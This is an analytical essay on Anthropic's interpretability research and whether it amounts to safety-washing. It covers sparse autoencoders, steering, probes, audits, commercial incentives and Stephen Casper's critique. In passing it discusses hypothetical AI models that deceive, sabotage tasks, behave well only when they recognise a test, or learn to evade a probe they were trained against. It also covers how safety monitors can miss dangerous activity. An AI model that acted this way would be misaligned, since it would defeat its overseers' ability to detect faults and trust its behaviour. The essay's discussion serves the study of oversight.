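# Anthropic's interpretability research as a commercial and reputational asset, and the charge of safety-washing

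## Interpretability at Anthropic and the meaning of safety-washing

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude family of large language models. Since its founding in 2021, it has also researched interpretability, the attempt to explain what an AI model does by examining the computations inside it. Anthropic describes this work as "a foundation for AI safety". The work has also brought the company attention, recruits and investors, and Anthropic hopes it will bring customers. Some critics accuse the company of safety-washing, which means gaining a reputation for safety that its work does not justify. Others accept that the research is sound but object to the activities it makes respectable. Defenders reply that a company selling AI has strong commercial reasons to understand its product, so profit and safety both motivate the research.

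### Why nobody can read a model's reasoning in its code

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, and another programmer can find the code for it. A language model's code defines a network and a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. The network's method for summarising a contract or refusing a request is somewhere in those weights, and no programmer wrote it. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

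Engineers can inspect every weight in a model and record what happens when it runs. Text enters the network as tokens (words or parts of words), and each of the network's many layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activity. But these numbers carry no labels. Researchers first hoped that each neuron, or unit of the network, would stand for one thing, and some neurons in image-recognition models did. Olah and others found one that responded to cars by drawing on neurons that detected wheels. But Amodei writes that most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The team's explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

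### Features, steering, probes and audits

If superposition is right, researchers should look for patterns across neurons. They call a pattern a feature when it corresponds to a recognisable concept, and they picture it as a direction in the space of possible activity. The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the recorded activity of the first. It rewrites each list of activity values as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once.

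A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a model's activity at one point consists of just three numbers, and that an SAE has learned four features:

| Feature | Direction | Strength | Strength after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 10 | 30 |
| fog | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| French text | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| software bug | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |

The model processes a sentence about a bridge in fog, and its activity is (6, 11, 4). A human reader can't interpret these three numbers individually. The SAE breaks them down into 10 × bridge + 5 × fog, which is (6, 8, 0) + (0, 3, 4). Steering means changing one of the strengths, here 10 and 5, while the model runs. If a researcher raises "bridge" from 10 to 30, the activity becomes (18, 24, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (18, 27, 4). The later layers compute from the altered numbers, and the model's output becomes more about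 bridges. Anthropic once let the public talk to a version of Claude steered this way towards the Golden Gate Bridge, without added instructions or further training.

The real procedure has the same form on a vastly larger scale. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their SAE approximates the activity **x** by

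x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where each d is a feature's direction, each f is its strength (never below zero) and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the total strength of the active features. The distance term keeps the description faithful; the penalty keeps it short. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activity, so up to about a third of it remained outside the description.

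People or another AI model read the passages on which an SAE feature is most active and propose a label, which then needs testing. For selected features, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the labelled concept was reliably present when the feature was active, and whether changing the feature changed the model's behaviour to match the concept. The second test matters because a pattern may accompany a computation without contributing to it.

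The underlying theory is disputed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition and could study neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that a neuron that had seemed to respond to both animal faces and the fronts of cars detects pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In the same article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautions that partial understanding is easier to get than a guarantee that nothing is missing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work important but the excitement around it excessive. If Cammarata is right, SAEs have been a detour, but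 steering would still work because it needs only a direction that has the expected effect.

A probe is simpler than an SAE. Researchers record the model's internal activity on many examples they have already labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a classifier to it. The classifier multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the example if the total exceeds a threshold. A probe takes little compute to run, but researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for, whereas an SAE may find a concept that nobody thought of.

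All of these can be used in a white-box audit, a safety examination in which the examiners study the model's internals as well as its outputs. Black-box examiners see only the model's answers and any reasoning it writes out. Access to the internals matters most when a model's words are a poor guide to its behaviour, for instance if it behaves well in a test because its internal activity represents the situation as a test.

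### The programme since 2021

Olah worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, where he leads that research. According to Amodei, the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction from the start and shifted its focus from image models to language models. In 2021 the team developed basic mathematics and software for this work and found some simple mechanisms, such as one for copying earlier text. Superposition then held up the work until SAEs offered a way around it. The team first reported success with SAEs on a single-layer model, in *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity* showed in May 2024 that the method also worked on a commercial model.

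A list of features shows little of how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 the team published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which follow the steps of a computation on a single prompt. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

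Anthropic's 2026 work aims at results that people can read more easily. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) uses two copies of Claude. One describes a piece of the model's internal activity in an English passage hundreds of tokens long, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that passage alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. The method works on the same principle as an SAE but produces prose instead of a list of features. The prose can be wrong, and Anthropic reports that it sometimes contains details absent from the text the model was processing. The company has nonetheless used the method to audit models before release.

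Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, published in July 2026, looked for the internal patterns that make Claude more likely to produce a given word later. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and a "spider" pattern appears partway through, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This change is much better evidence than the pattern's presence alone, because it shows that the later steps depend on the pattern.

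Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how networks work by taking them apart into interpretable components. In December, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that over the past year the team had moved substantially towards research that should affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text for black-box monitoring to examine. SAEs remain in use, with new work on them in Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026).

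### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. The stock example is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and also saves the hotel laundry costs. Adam Scholl proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a July 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that as AI safety attracted more money and talent, more people would have reason to present their projects as safer than they were. He pointed to a company that claimed the safest route to general intelligence was to train models to use every software interface in the world. Scholl may not have been the first to use the word, since a commenter recalled hearing it often among people who worked on AI ethics in 2018.

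Scholl conceded that greenwashing often does some good, a point that many later users of the term "safety-washing" have dropped. He guessed that the towel notices have a mildly positive effect and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care.

Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (January 2023) brought the idea to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. She defined it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety high priority. The tactics she listed include choosing a convenient approach to safety, and building up a safety team and showing it to the press while giving it little power. One reader replied that the comparison with greenwashing is flawed because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct way to make AI safe. The reader warned that the accusation could therefore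 be used to attack anyone who favours a different approach. This objection is persuasive for interpretability, since researchers disagree in good faith about how much it can deliver.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, defined the term more narrowly, in a way they could test, as presenting gains in a model's general ability as progress on safety. They condensed the scores of dozens of models on standard ability tests into a single number per model, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. About half of the benchmarks correlated closely. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a developer could improve a model's "truthfulness" simply by making it bigger. Measures of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) showed no such pattern.

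These results don't show whether Anthropic's programme is safety-washing, because Ren and colleagues left out research on transparency, the area that includes interpretability, for lack of well-established benchmarks. Their explanation of how safety-washing comes about is more relevant here. They blame public relations and "safety by association", the habit of counting whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher produces as safety research.

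### Three separate charges

Complaints about Anthropic's interpretability work tend to run together three accusations, which call for different evidence.

One is overstatement, where the company claims more for its results than they support. The figures above include a small example. Amodei writes that the team found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Templeton and colleagues had reported that roughly 65% of the features in their largest SAE never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. They also warned readers not to infer much from the existence of features for deception or power-seeking, and Amodei himself added that the team had found only a small fraction of the concepts probably present. This kind of overstatement arises when a paper's results are retold, and readers can correct for it by reading the paper. Repeated announcements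 also raise suspicion. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the July results, opens with the question of how many times Anthropic has now announced that it can read Claude's thoughts. Independent checks help, and the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic released with the July paper include a replication of some findings on a model whose weights are public.

Another accusation is that Anthropic chooses projects to impress people rather than to be useful. Even an accurate paper can describe work chosen for that reason. Assessing the accusation requires knowing what else the team could have done and what came of the work it did. Lindsey's announcement confirms that the team's main effort had long served a distant goal, but this evidence is ambiguous because one would expect a distant goal from either basic science or work done for show.

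The remaining charge is legitimation, the complaint that sound research makes the dangerous activity of building ever more capable AI models look acceptable to recruits, officials and the public. This charge can hold even if the other two fail. Suppose every paper were accurate and the team had chosen every project because it expected the work to reduce risk. An engineer might still take a job training frontier models, the most capable current models, because the interpretability research convinced her that Anthropic was a responsible place to do it. A legislator might still decide that a company that studies its products so carefully needs no stricter rules. If building these models is as dangerous as the critics believe, the research would then have added to the danger even though everything in it was true. Good research may even do this more effectively than bad research, because it persuades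 people who would see through a stunt. Scholl's own example of greenwashing is similar, since the oil company Chevron really did maintain the butterfly preserve it advertised.

Sincerity does not answer the charge of safety-washing, because the charge is about the research's effects rather than its motives. The charge depends on two premises that no interpretability paper can establish. The first is that frontier development is too dangerous to continue as it does now. The second is that the research adds more to that danger, by making people accept frontier development, than it removes by making models safer. A reader who rejects the first premise has no reason to object to research that makes such development more acceptable. For a reader who accepts it, proof that a white-box audit had caught a real fault in a model would count in Anthropic's favour, but it would have to be weighed against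 any work engineers did on frontier models, and any rules legislators did not write, because the research had made the development seem acceptable.

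## The view that commercial incentive and safety value align

Anthropic's defenders accept that interpretability is good for the company's business and count this in its favour. If customers will pay for AI that people can understand, Anthropic can fund safety research from its sales, and rivals competing for those customers will have to do similar research. Dario Amodei made most of this case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

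### The cost of not understanding models

Amodei traces many of AI's risks to the fact that nobody can see how a model arrives at its outputs. Training might unintentionally teach a model to deceive people or seek power. He compares testing a model's behaviour for deceit to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Opacity also makes it hard to tell whether the danger is real. When he wrote the essay, researchers had induced models to lie in somewhat artificial experiments, but he knew of no solid evidence that a model had schemed for power in ordinary use. Some people found the theoretical arguments for such scheming convincing and others laughable, and he sympathised with both.

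The same ignorance makes misuse harder to prevent. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying prompts until one works. Amodei writes that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

He also counts lost business among the harms. Companies keep AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because they can't set firm limits on its mistakes. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, so they can't leave those decisions to a model nobody can explain. Models have become much better at predicting DNA and protein data, but scientists often can't make sense of the patterns these models find. Because the risks and the lost sales have the same cause, he thinks the same research can reduce both.

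Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI". A developer would scan a model for tendencies to lie, weaknesses to jailbreaks and other faults, train the model to correct them, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei gives no figure for "reliably", and nobody can say what share of a model's problems a tool has found without knowing how many there are. Researchers can get round this by planting faults. If one team hides 50 faults in various models and another team finds 40, the detection rate is 80% for faults of that kind. Amodei describes a similar exercise, in which one team gave a model a fault and several others looked for it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Faults that arise by themselves in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

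The 2027 goal is ambitious by Amodei's own reckoning. He would bet strongly on a reliable MRI for even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The goal is therefore closer to when he thought people might need the tool than to when he expected it to be ready.

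### From public good to commercial advantage

Amodei wanted other companies, universities and independent researchers to work on interpretability too. He added that Anthropic would look for commercial uses of it "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. Competitors who didn't want this to happen, he wrote, should invest more in interpretability themselves.

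Earlier that spring, Amodei had described the research differently in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The council's president, Michael Froman, asked what he would say to a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was all marketing. Amodei cited interpretability first. He said it had no commercial value for the first four years and that such value was only now appearing "a little bit in the distance". Despite fierce competition, he said, Anthropic had kept a team on it throughout because understanding these models was a public good, and it had published all of that work.

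These statements are consistent if they describe different stages of one project, and an earlier interview supports that reading. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, Amodei said that interpretability had no commercial application yet, but that Anthropic was running some early trials and would probably find one eventually. By April 2025 he had gone from expecting a commercial use to planning one.

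But the research had "no commercial value" only in the sense that it had not yet produced anything to sell. In the same answer to Fridman, Amodei said that interpretability often drew recruits to Anthropic, and that Anthropic lost some of this competitive advantage when other companies set up their own teams. So the research was already helping Anthropic compete for staff while it had no product, which weakens the claim as an answer to Froman's cynic. Economists call an action a costly signal if it shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not find it worthwhile. Paying a team for four years with no product in view is a fairly good signal, but a weaker one if the team was also attracting scarce researchers, and how much weaker depends on what the team cost.

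The same research also cannot easily be both a public good and a unique advantage. Rivals can use whatever Anthropic publishes, so a lasting advantage has to come from unpublished work or from applying the published methods faster than anyone else. If interpretability starts to win contracts, Anthropic will have a reason to publish less of it.

By December 2025 Amodei was presenting the overlap between safety and sales as something the company had discovered. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that he saw "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarised his argument more strongly, saying that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. In the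 original article, Kahn himself writes that businesses care about interpretability, while the words he quotes from Amodei concern trust and reliability. The difference matters because a model can be reliable without anyone understanding it.

Amodei does not claim that profit and safety always coincide. He told Kahn that companies funded by advertising have a reason to make their products addictive, and that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives. In a 2026 interview quoted by TechRadar, he said it was "far better to pick a business model that's compatible with your values" than to face betraying them or becoming irrelevant. Even so, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October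 before it sold shares to the public, tells investors that the company has a legal duty to balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. That duty would be unnecessary if these interests never conflicted. The most defensible version of the view is therefore that safety and profit overlap in some areas, including interpretability.

That version rests on four premises:

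1. Buyers will pay for models that people can understand.
2. The tools that buyers pay for also find dangerous behaviour.
3. Competitors copy these tools.
4. The gain in safety outweighs any speed that the research adds to AI development.

Without copying, the argument would still give Anthropic a reason to make its own models safer. It can't do without the other three.

### What buyers can observe

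Mortgage lending is the defenders' best example. Suppose a model rejects an application, and an investigator finds that a feature for recent missed payments was active. When she lowers that feature and reruns the model, it approves the loan. The lender now has evidence for the reason it gives the applicant. If lowering a feature for the applicant's nationality had changed the decision instead, the same test would have exposed discrimination the lender never intended. The lender, as a customer, wants understanding for its own sake, and the method that provides it can also find hidden faults.

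Most business customers want reliability, not interpretability specifically. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei said that enterprises care about reliable systems for valuable work such as software development, and one of his sales executives told Kahn that buyers want to know whether the model does what they asked. Customers who want reliability will buy whatever provides it most cheaply, which may not be interpretability.

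Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat in mid-2025 that interpretability is valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" to make models behave safely. Many of the most effective techniques, such as filtering a model's answers before anyone sees them, don't require examining the model's internals. He also warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand how it works internally. People judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions.

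Kapoor's view is compatible with interpretability being useful for safety, just as seat belts are useful though neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash. The view is a stronger objection to the claim that buyers will pay for understanding. If a filter makes a model reliable enough for a customer, that customer has no reason to pay for research into the model's internals. Consistent with this, the measures that Kahn lists as making Claude secure do not include interpretability. They include training the model on written principles, removing dangerous material from its training data, screening prompts and answers with other AI models, and employing people to attack it.

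Kapoor's argument is weaker on deception. Testing works well for aircraft engines because an engine runs the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A model that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test, and a filter that checks its answers would find nothing wrong with them. Detecting such deception is Amodei's main reason for wanting to see inside the model, but buyers are least likely to pay for this use of interpretability.

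A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a company gives a model 100,000 tasks a month, and the model makes an ordinary mistake on 1 task in 100 and deliberately sabotages 1 in 10 million. The company sees 1,000 mistakes a month and would pay to halve them. It can expect one act of sabotage about every eight years, and may not recognise it, so it has little reason to pay much to prevent it. But Anthropic claimed about 300,000 business customers in late 2025. If each used the model this much, there would be 3,000 acts of sabotage a month across all of them. The buyers also wouldn't bear all the harm. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be Anthropic customers.

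Defenders can reply that customers' money helps even if customers don't care about deception. A company that sells explanations to banks has to hire interpretability researchers, write software and develop methods such as SAEs, all of which it can also use to look for deception. This is a good reply, but Anthropic's own priorities still determine whether anyone uses those tools to look for the worst dangers. A probe that flags invented facts won't flag deception unless someone trains it to, and somebody at Anthropic has to decide to build a deception probe when no customer has asked for one.

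Commercial pressure could also ruin the tools as safety checks. Suppose Anthropic has a probe that detects invented facts, and its engineers reward the model during training whenever the probe detects none. The model may learn to stop inventing facts, or to invent them in a way the probe misses. The probe gives the same result in both cases, so the engineers can no longer rely on it. Amodei warns about this in a footnote to his essay, where he wants developers to treat interpretability like an exam the model has never seen. They should be very hesitant to train important models directly on its results, and they should limit how often those results guide changes within a training run, because each use leaks a little information about the exam. A company that followed this advice would sometimes have to forgo an improvement its customers would notice.

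### Why competitors might copy

Amodei calls his theory of how Anthropic can improve the rest of the industry a "race to the top". Fortune (2025) contrasts it with a "race to the bottom", in which companies release products as fast as they can without regard for the risks. Interpretability was Amodei's main example when he explained the idea to Fridman. He said Anthropic set up an interpretability team and published its results, which attracted recruits. He encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had chosen Anthropic, and soon those companies had interpretability teams too. Some rivals were inspired by the research, he said, while others worried about looking less responsible. Once they had caught up, Anthropic had to find another good practice to set itself apart.

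Copying on this scale would eventually end Anthropic's advantage, but the commercial incentive could remain. If banks came to expect explanations for every decision, a supplier that stopped providing them would lose the banks' business, even though explanations no longer gave any supplier an edge.

In the essay, Amodei proposed that governments encourage the race by requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. He opposed requiring the tests themselves at that stage because the methods were too immature for a law to specify.

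The evidence that rivals copied Anthropic is thin. The account comes from Amodei himself, who named no company that had followed. Olah had already done interpretability research at Google and OpenAI, and Amodei writes that Anthropic found its use for SAEs "in parallel with others". Other companies would probably have done some of their research anyway. Similarly, Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies resemble Anthropic's, but that large companies facing similar pressure from regulators may have arrived at them separately.

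Dubach also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. I expect the opposite for features that customers want, since OpenAI would have good reason to match one that was costing it sales. The argument is stronger for practices that customers never see. A company that fears looking irresponsible can satisfy its critics by hiring an interpretability team and publishing papers. It can do this without letting the team's findings delay a release, even though such delays would do the most for safety.

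### Whether the research speeds up AI

Some people who worry about AI risk had long predicted that interpretability would be dual-use, helping to make models more capable as well as safer. Others doubted that it would ever be useful enough to matter compared with research aimed directly at capability. When Amodei said he expected interpretability to bring a commercial advantage, at least one of these doubters saw a reason to reconsider. A harsher critic complained that Amodei was presenting a short-term capability advantage as a contribution to safety, and argued that the two conflict in a race between companies.

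A commercial advantage isn't always an advantage in capability. A model whose mortgage rejections can be explained is easier to sell to a bank but no better at biology or hacking. But interpretability could still speed up AI development in several ways. Engineers who learn why a model fails at a task may be able to make it succeed. Explanations that satisfy regulators open new markets, and the revenue can pay for training larger models. Rivals may then spend more to keep up.

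Amodei's advice against training on interpretability results is a partial answer, since it rules out the most direct way of using them to improve performance. But he also compares the process to doctors scanning a patient, treating them and scanning again, so developers would still use what they found to improve the model.

His broader reply is that AI will advance anyway, like a bus that people can steer but not stop, and that interpretability is in a race with the intelligence of models. On this view, the research helps safety if it speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up AI. Suppose that interpretability needs six more years to mature and dangerously powerful AI is four years away, so that for two years people will be running systems they can't check. If commercial funding cuts the six years to four, and the extra revenue brings powerful AI forward by six months, the dangerous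 period shrinks to six months. If the funding brings interpretability forward by only three months and AI still arrives six months sooner, the period grows to two years and three months. Nobody has measured either effect, so the claim that the gain outweighs the added speed is a guess.

The reply that AI will advance anyway also fits badly with the race to the top. If rivals copy Anthropic's safety research, they presumably also respond when it releases a stronger model or wins their customers. Defenders can't assume that Anthropic strongly influences its competitors' safety practices but barely affects the pace of AI development. Dubach notes that Anthropic can only raise its rivals' standards by staying competitive in developing the technology it calls dangerous.

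In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting AI that builds better AI at the core of its business plan. He adds that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If he is right, any money that interpretability earns will go to a company that is trying to make AI advance much faster.

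Amodei has another argument, which I think is his best on this point. He doubts that companies could agree to slow down under present commercial pressure, which he likens to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thinks that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. Governments could help by restricting exports of AI chips to China, which he thinks could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years. They could then use part of that lead to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems. Research that made such a pause possible could easily be worth some added speed in AI development beforehand. But here the commercial incentive conflicts with safety, because the finding that would do most for safety would also stop Anthropic from selling its best model.

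## The view that the research is chosen and presented for show

The fullest case that Anthropic picks interpretability research for its effect on an audience is *EIS XIII*, by Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT who posts on LessWrong as scasper. He posted it on 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It belongs to his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS), where he had argued since early 2023 that engineers got little practical use out of interpretability. In May 2023 he discussed the series on the podcast AXRP, along with his work on testing whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are faults deliberately hidden in a network. He had therefore been judging interpretability by its practical use well before he applied that standard to Anthropic's paper.

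### Ten predictions and a score

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. The prediction site Manifold later quoted them in full in the question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The table paraphrases them and gives Casper's own judgement of the outcomes.

| Prediction | Probability | In the paper? | Points |
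|---|---|---|---|
| People look at the text that activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Researchers pick features that look interpretable and steer the model with them | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked example suggests that SAEs could do some useful type of debugging | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE beats other cheap ways of fine-tuning it | 20% | No | −0.20 |
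| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities that were absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Researchers find and fix a fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| An SAE detects unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, by reconstructing their activity badly | 15% | No | −0.15 |
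| Researchers train a model to behave well while they disturb its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Researchers make edits that they did not choose by looking at the features first | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **374%** | **3 of 10** | **−0.74** |

If Casper had given something a probability of p, the paper earned 1 − p points for including it and lost p points for leaving it out. The total is therefore the number of things the paper contained minus the number he expected. His probabilities add up to 3.74, and the paper contained 3, so it scored −0.74.

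Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but said it fell short of his expectations. He wrote that he was "beginning to be concerned" that Anthropic's recent approach to interpretability "might be better explained by safety washing than practical safety work". He called his post a curt editorial that he hoped to revisit, and added that SAE research was not entirely misguided.

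The score gives this concern little support. All ten predictions came out the way Casper had thought more likely, so by his own numbers this was the most likely combination of results. If the predictions were independent, he had given a paper with none of the last seven items about a one-in-three chance. Any one of those items would have raised the score to +0.26. A commenter called sanxiyn defended him by pointing out that a profitable company's shares still fall when its profits disappoint investors. The comparison fairly describes what Casper meant, but the paper fell only slightly short of his expectations.

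The method also depends on how researchers divide their work into papers. When Casper made similar predictions in October 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that if the team had a good result on one item, it would probably publish a paper about that item alone. Casper called this a good point and promised not to complain much if the next paper did one thing really well. The objection applies equally to his May predictions. Anthropic's paper tested whether SAEs would work on a large model, and researchers would not normally include seven studies of practical uses in such a paper.

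Casper also complained that each new Anthropic paper came with a batch of posts from the company and its staff announcing groundbreaking progress. The company did not submit the work to peer review, and the new paper left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a pattern seems to have a clear meaning but doesn't. He thought the paper's general claims were slippery. "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" is true if it means that some SAE features are interpretable, but many readers will take it to mean that SAEs make large models interpretable. Most seriously, he said that members of the team knew about the demand for practical tests but had not run them, while still saying that real-world safety motivated their work.

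### Usefulness as the standard

Casper's standard is that an interpretability method should beat simpler methods, called baselines, at a task somebody needs done. He notes that researchers had asked this of interpretability for most of a decade.

Suppose a model writes insecure code in 20 of every 100 programming tasks. Researchers find a feature for security flaws and reduce its activation, and the figure falls to 8. The effect is real and makes a good demonstration. But an engineer could also train the model a little more on examples of secure code, which might bring the figure down to 4 with less damage to the model's other work. The researchers would then have used a lot of computing power on the second-best repair. If they report only the fall from 20 to 8, the engineer can't tell whether to use their method.

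Casper also objected to the order in which researchers choose their examples. He called the results "streetlight" demos, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. A researcher who first searches for a clear feature and then steers the model with it has chosen a task that the method can do. If only one in a thousand of the roughly 12 million active features in the largest SAE allowed clean steering, the researchers would still have 12,000 striking examples to choose from.

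Zack M. Davis asked in the comments whether steering was already a practical task, since it might avoid some of the failures of training a model on human ratings. Casper replied that the steering experiments were good and that he had counted them towards his third prediction. To show that SAEs were competitive, he wanted researchers to take a list of edits drawn up by someone else, make them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of other editing methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE takes so much computing before anyone can make the first edit, but he still thought one was needed.

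Templeton and colleagues disclosed that they had chosen their first four features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, because those were straightforward to interpret, and that the four were not representative of the rest. For features like these, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a proposed label matched the text that activated the feature. They also examined randomly sampled features and compared features with neurons. So "cherry-picked" is an accurate description of the paper's examples but not of all its evidence.

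Still, these checks establish whether a label fits, not whether anyone can use the feature. The paper's own warning about deception features applies here. A model trained on many novels needs some way to represent lying even if it never lies, so an auditor can't tell from such a feature whether the model deceives people.

Another commenter, Aaron Scher, examined whether the features could be used in a safety monitor that raises an alarm when a dangerous feature is active. Such a monitor works best if a feature's activity rises with how closely the text relates to the concept. Scher looked at the feature for AI systems that escape human control, and found that a passage about machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own activated it only weakly. A monitor with a high threshold would miss that passage, and one with a threshold near zero would raise an alarm at the slightest activity.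 He admitted that he had picked the example himself, so it shows a possible problem but not how common it is. He also asked whether steering the sycophancy features changed a model's scores on sycophancy benchmarks, which the paper had not tested.

Casper did name SAE research that he thought came closer to his standard. In 2024, Marks and colleagues removed an unwanted signal from a classifier without labelled examples that separated it from the signal they wanted to keep. Ordinary retraining would have been difficult without such examples, so here the SAE offered an advantage that an engineer might need.

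### What the commenters conceded and disputed

Few of those who replied to Casper claimed that the paper had met his standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the work was useful but agreed with several of the complaints. He thought others had systematically overrated the Anthropic team's research and that the team could do more to prevent this. He found such overrating worrying in a field that aims to test for subtle and dangerous faults. He would have been more excited by simple tools that worked than by more papers of this kind.

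Greenblatt also doubted the team's long-term safety plan, often called enumerative safety, which is to list all of a model's features and check that none of them indicates hidden deception. He thought this would probably need much better technology to provide more than "a bit or two of evidence". One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. If an auditor thought there was a 20% chance that a model was deceptive, two bits of reassuring evidence would lower this to about 6%. That would be useful, but few people would rely heavily on it if the model were dangerous. An incomplete list is a particular problem because the deceptive feature may be among those missing.

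Chris Leong defended the choice of project. He thought it important to learn whether SAEs worked on large models, since people could have argued in advance that they would do better or worse there. Independent researchers couldn't run this experiment, though they could run some of the others Casper wanted. He also thought a few eye-catching results helped build interest in the field. After reading Casper's summary, which he had at first skipped, Leong softened his objection and said he would be more inclined to agree if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing the method's robustness.

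Leong's division of labour is sensible, but Anthropic's secrecy limits it. Templeton and colleagues say that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons, and they do not disclose even its size. Outsiders can compare SAEs with baselines on small public models, but only Anthropic, or someone it gave access to the model, could have made the same comparison on the features in this paper. The argument that a large laboratory should run the experiments nobody else can therefore applies to the missing comparisons too.

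Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed Casper's narrower suggestion that Anthropic's publicity contributed to a policy memo in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrongly claimed that developers had solved the black-box problem. Nanda blamed the firm's dishonesty instead, agreeing with Cody Rushing, who had pointed out that Anthropic never claimed to have solved it. But Rushing accepted most of Casper's post and thought that Anthropic did overstate how useful interpretability was. Casper called these objections "basically fair" but maintained that broad claims about interpretable features encourage the misunderstanding.

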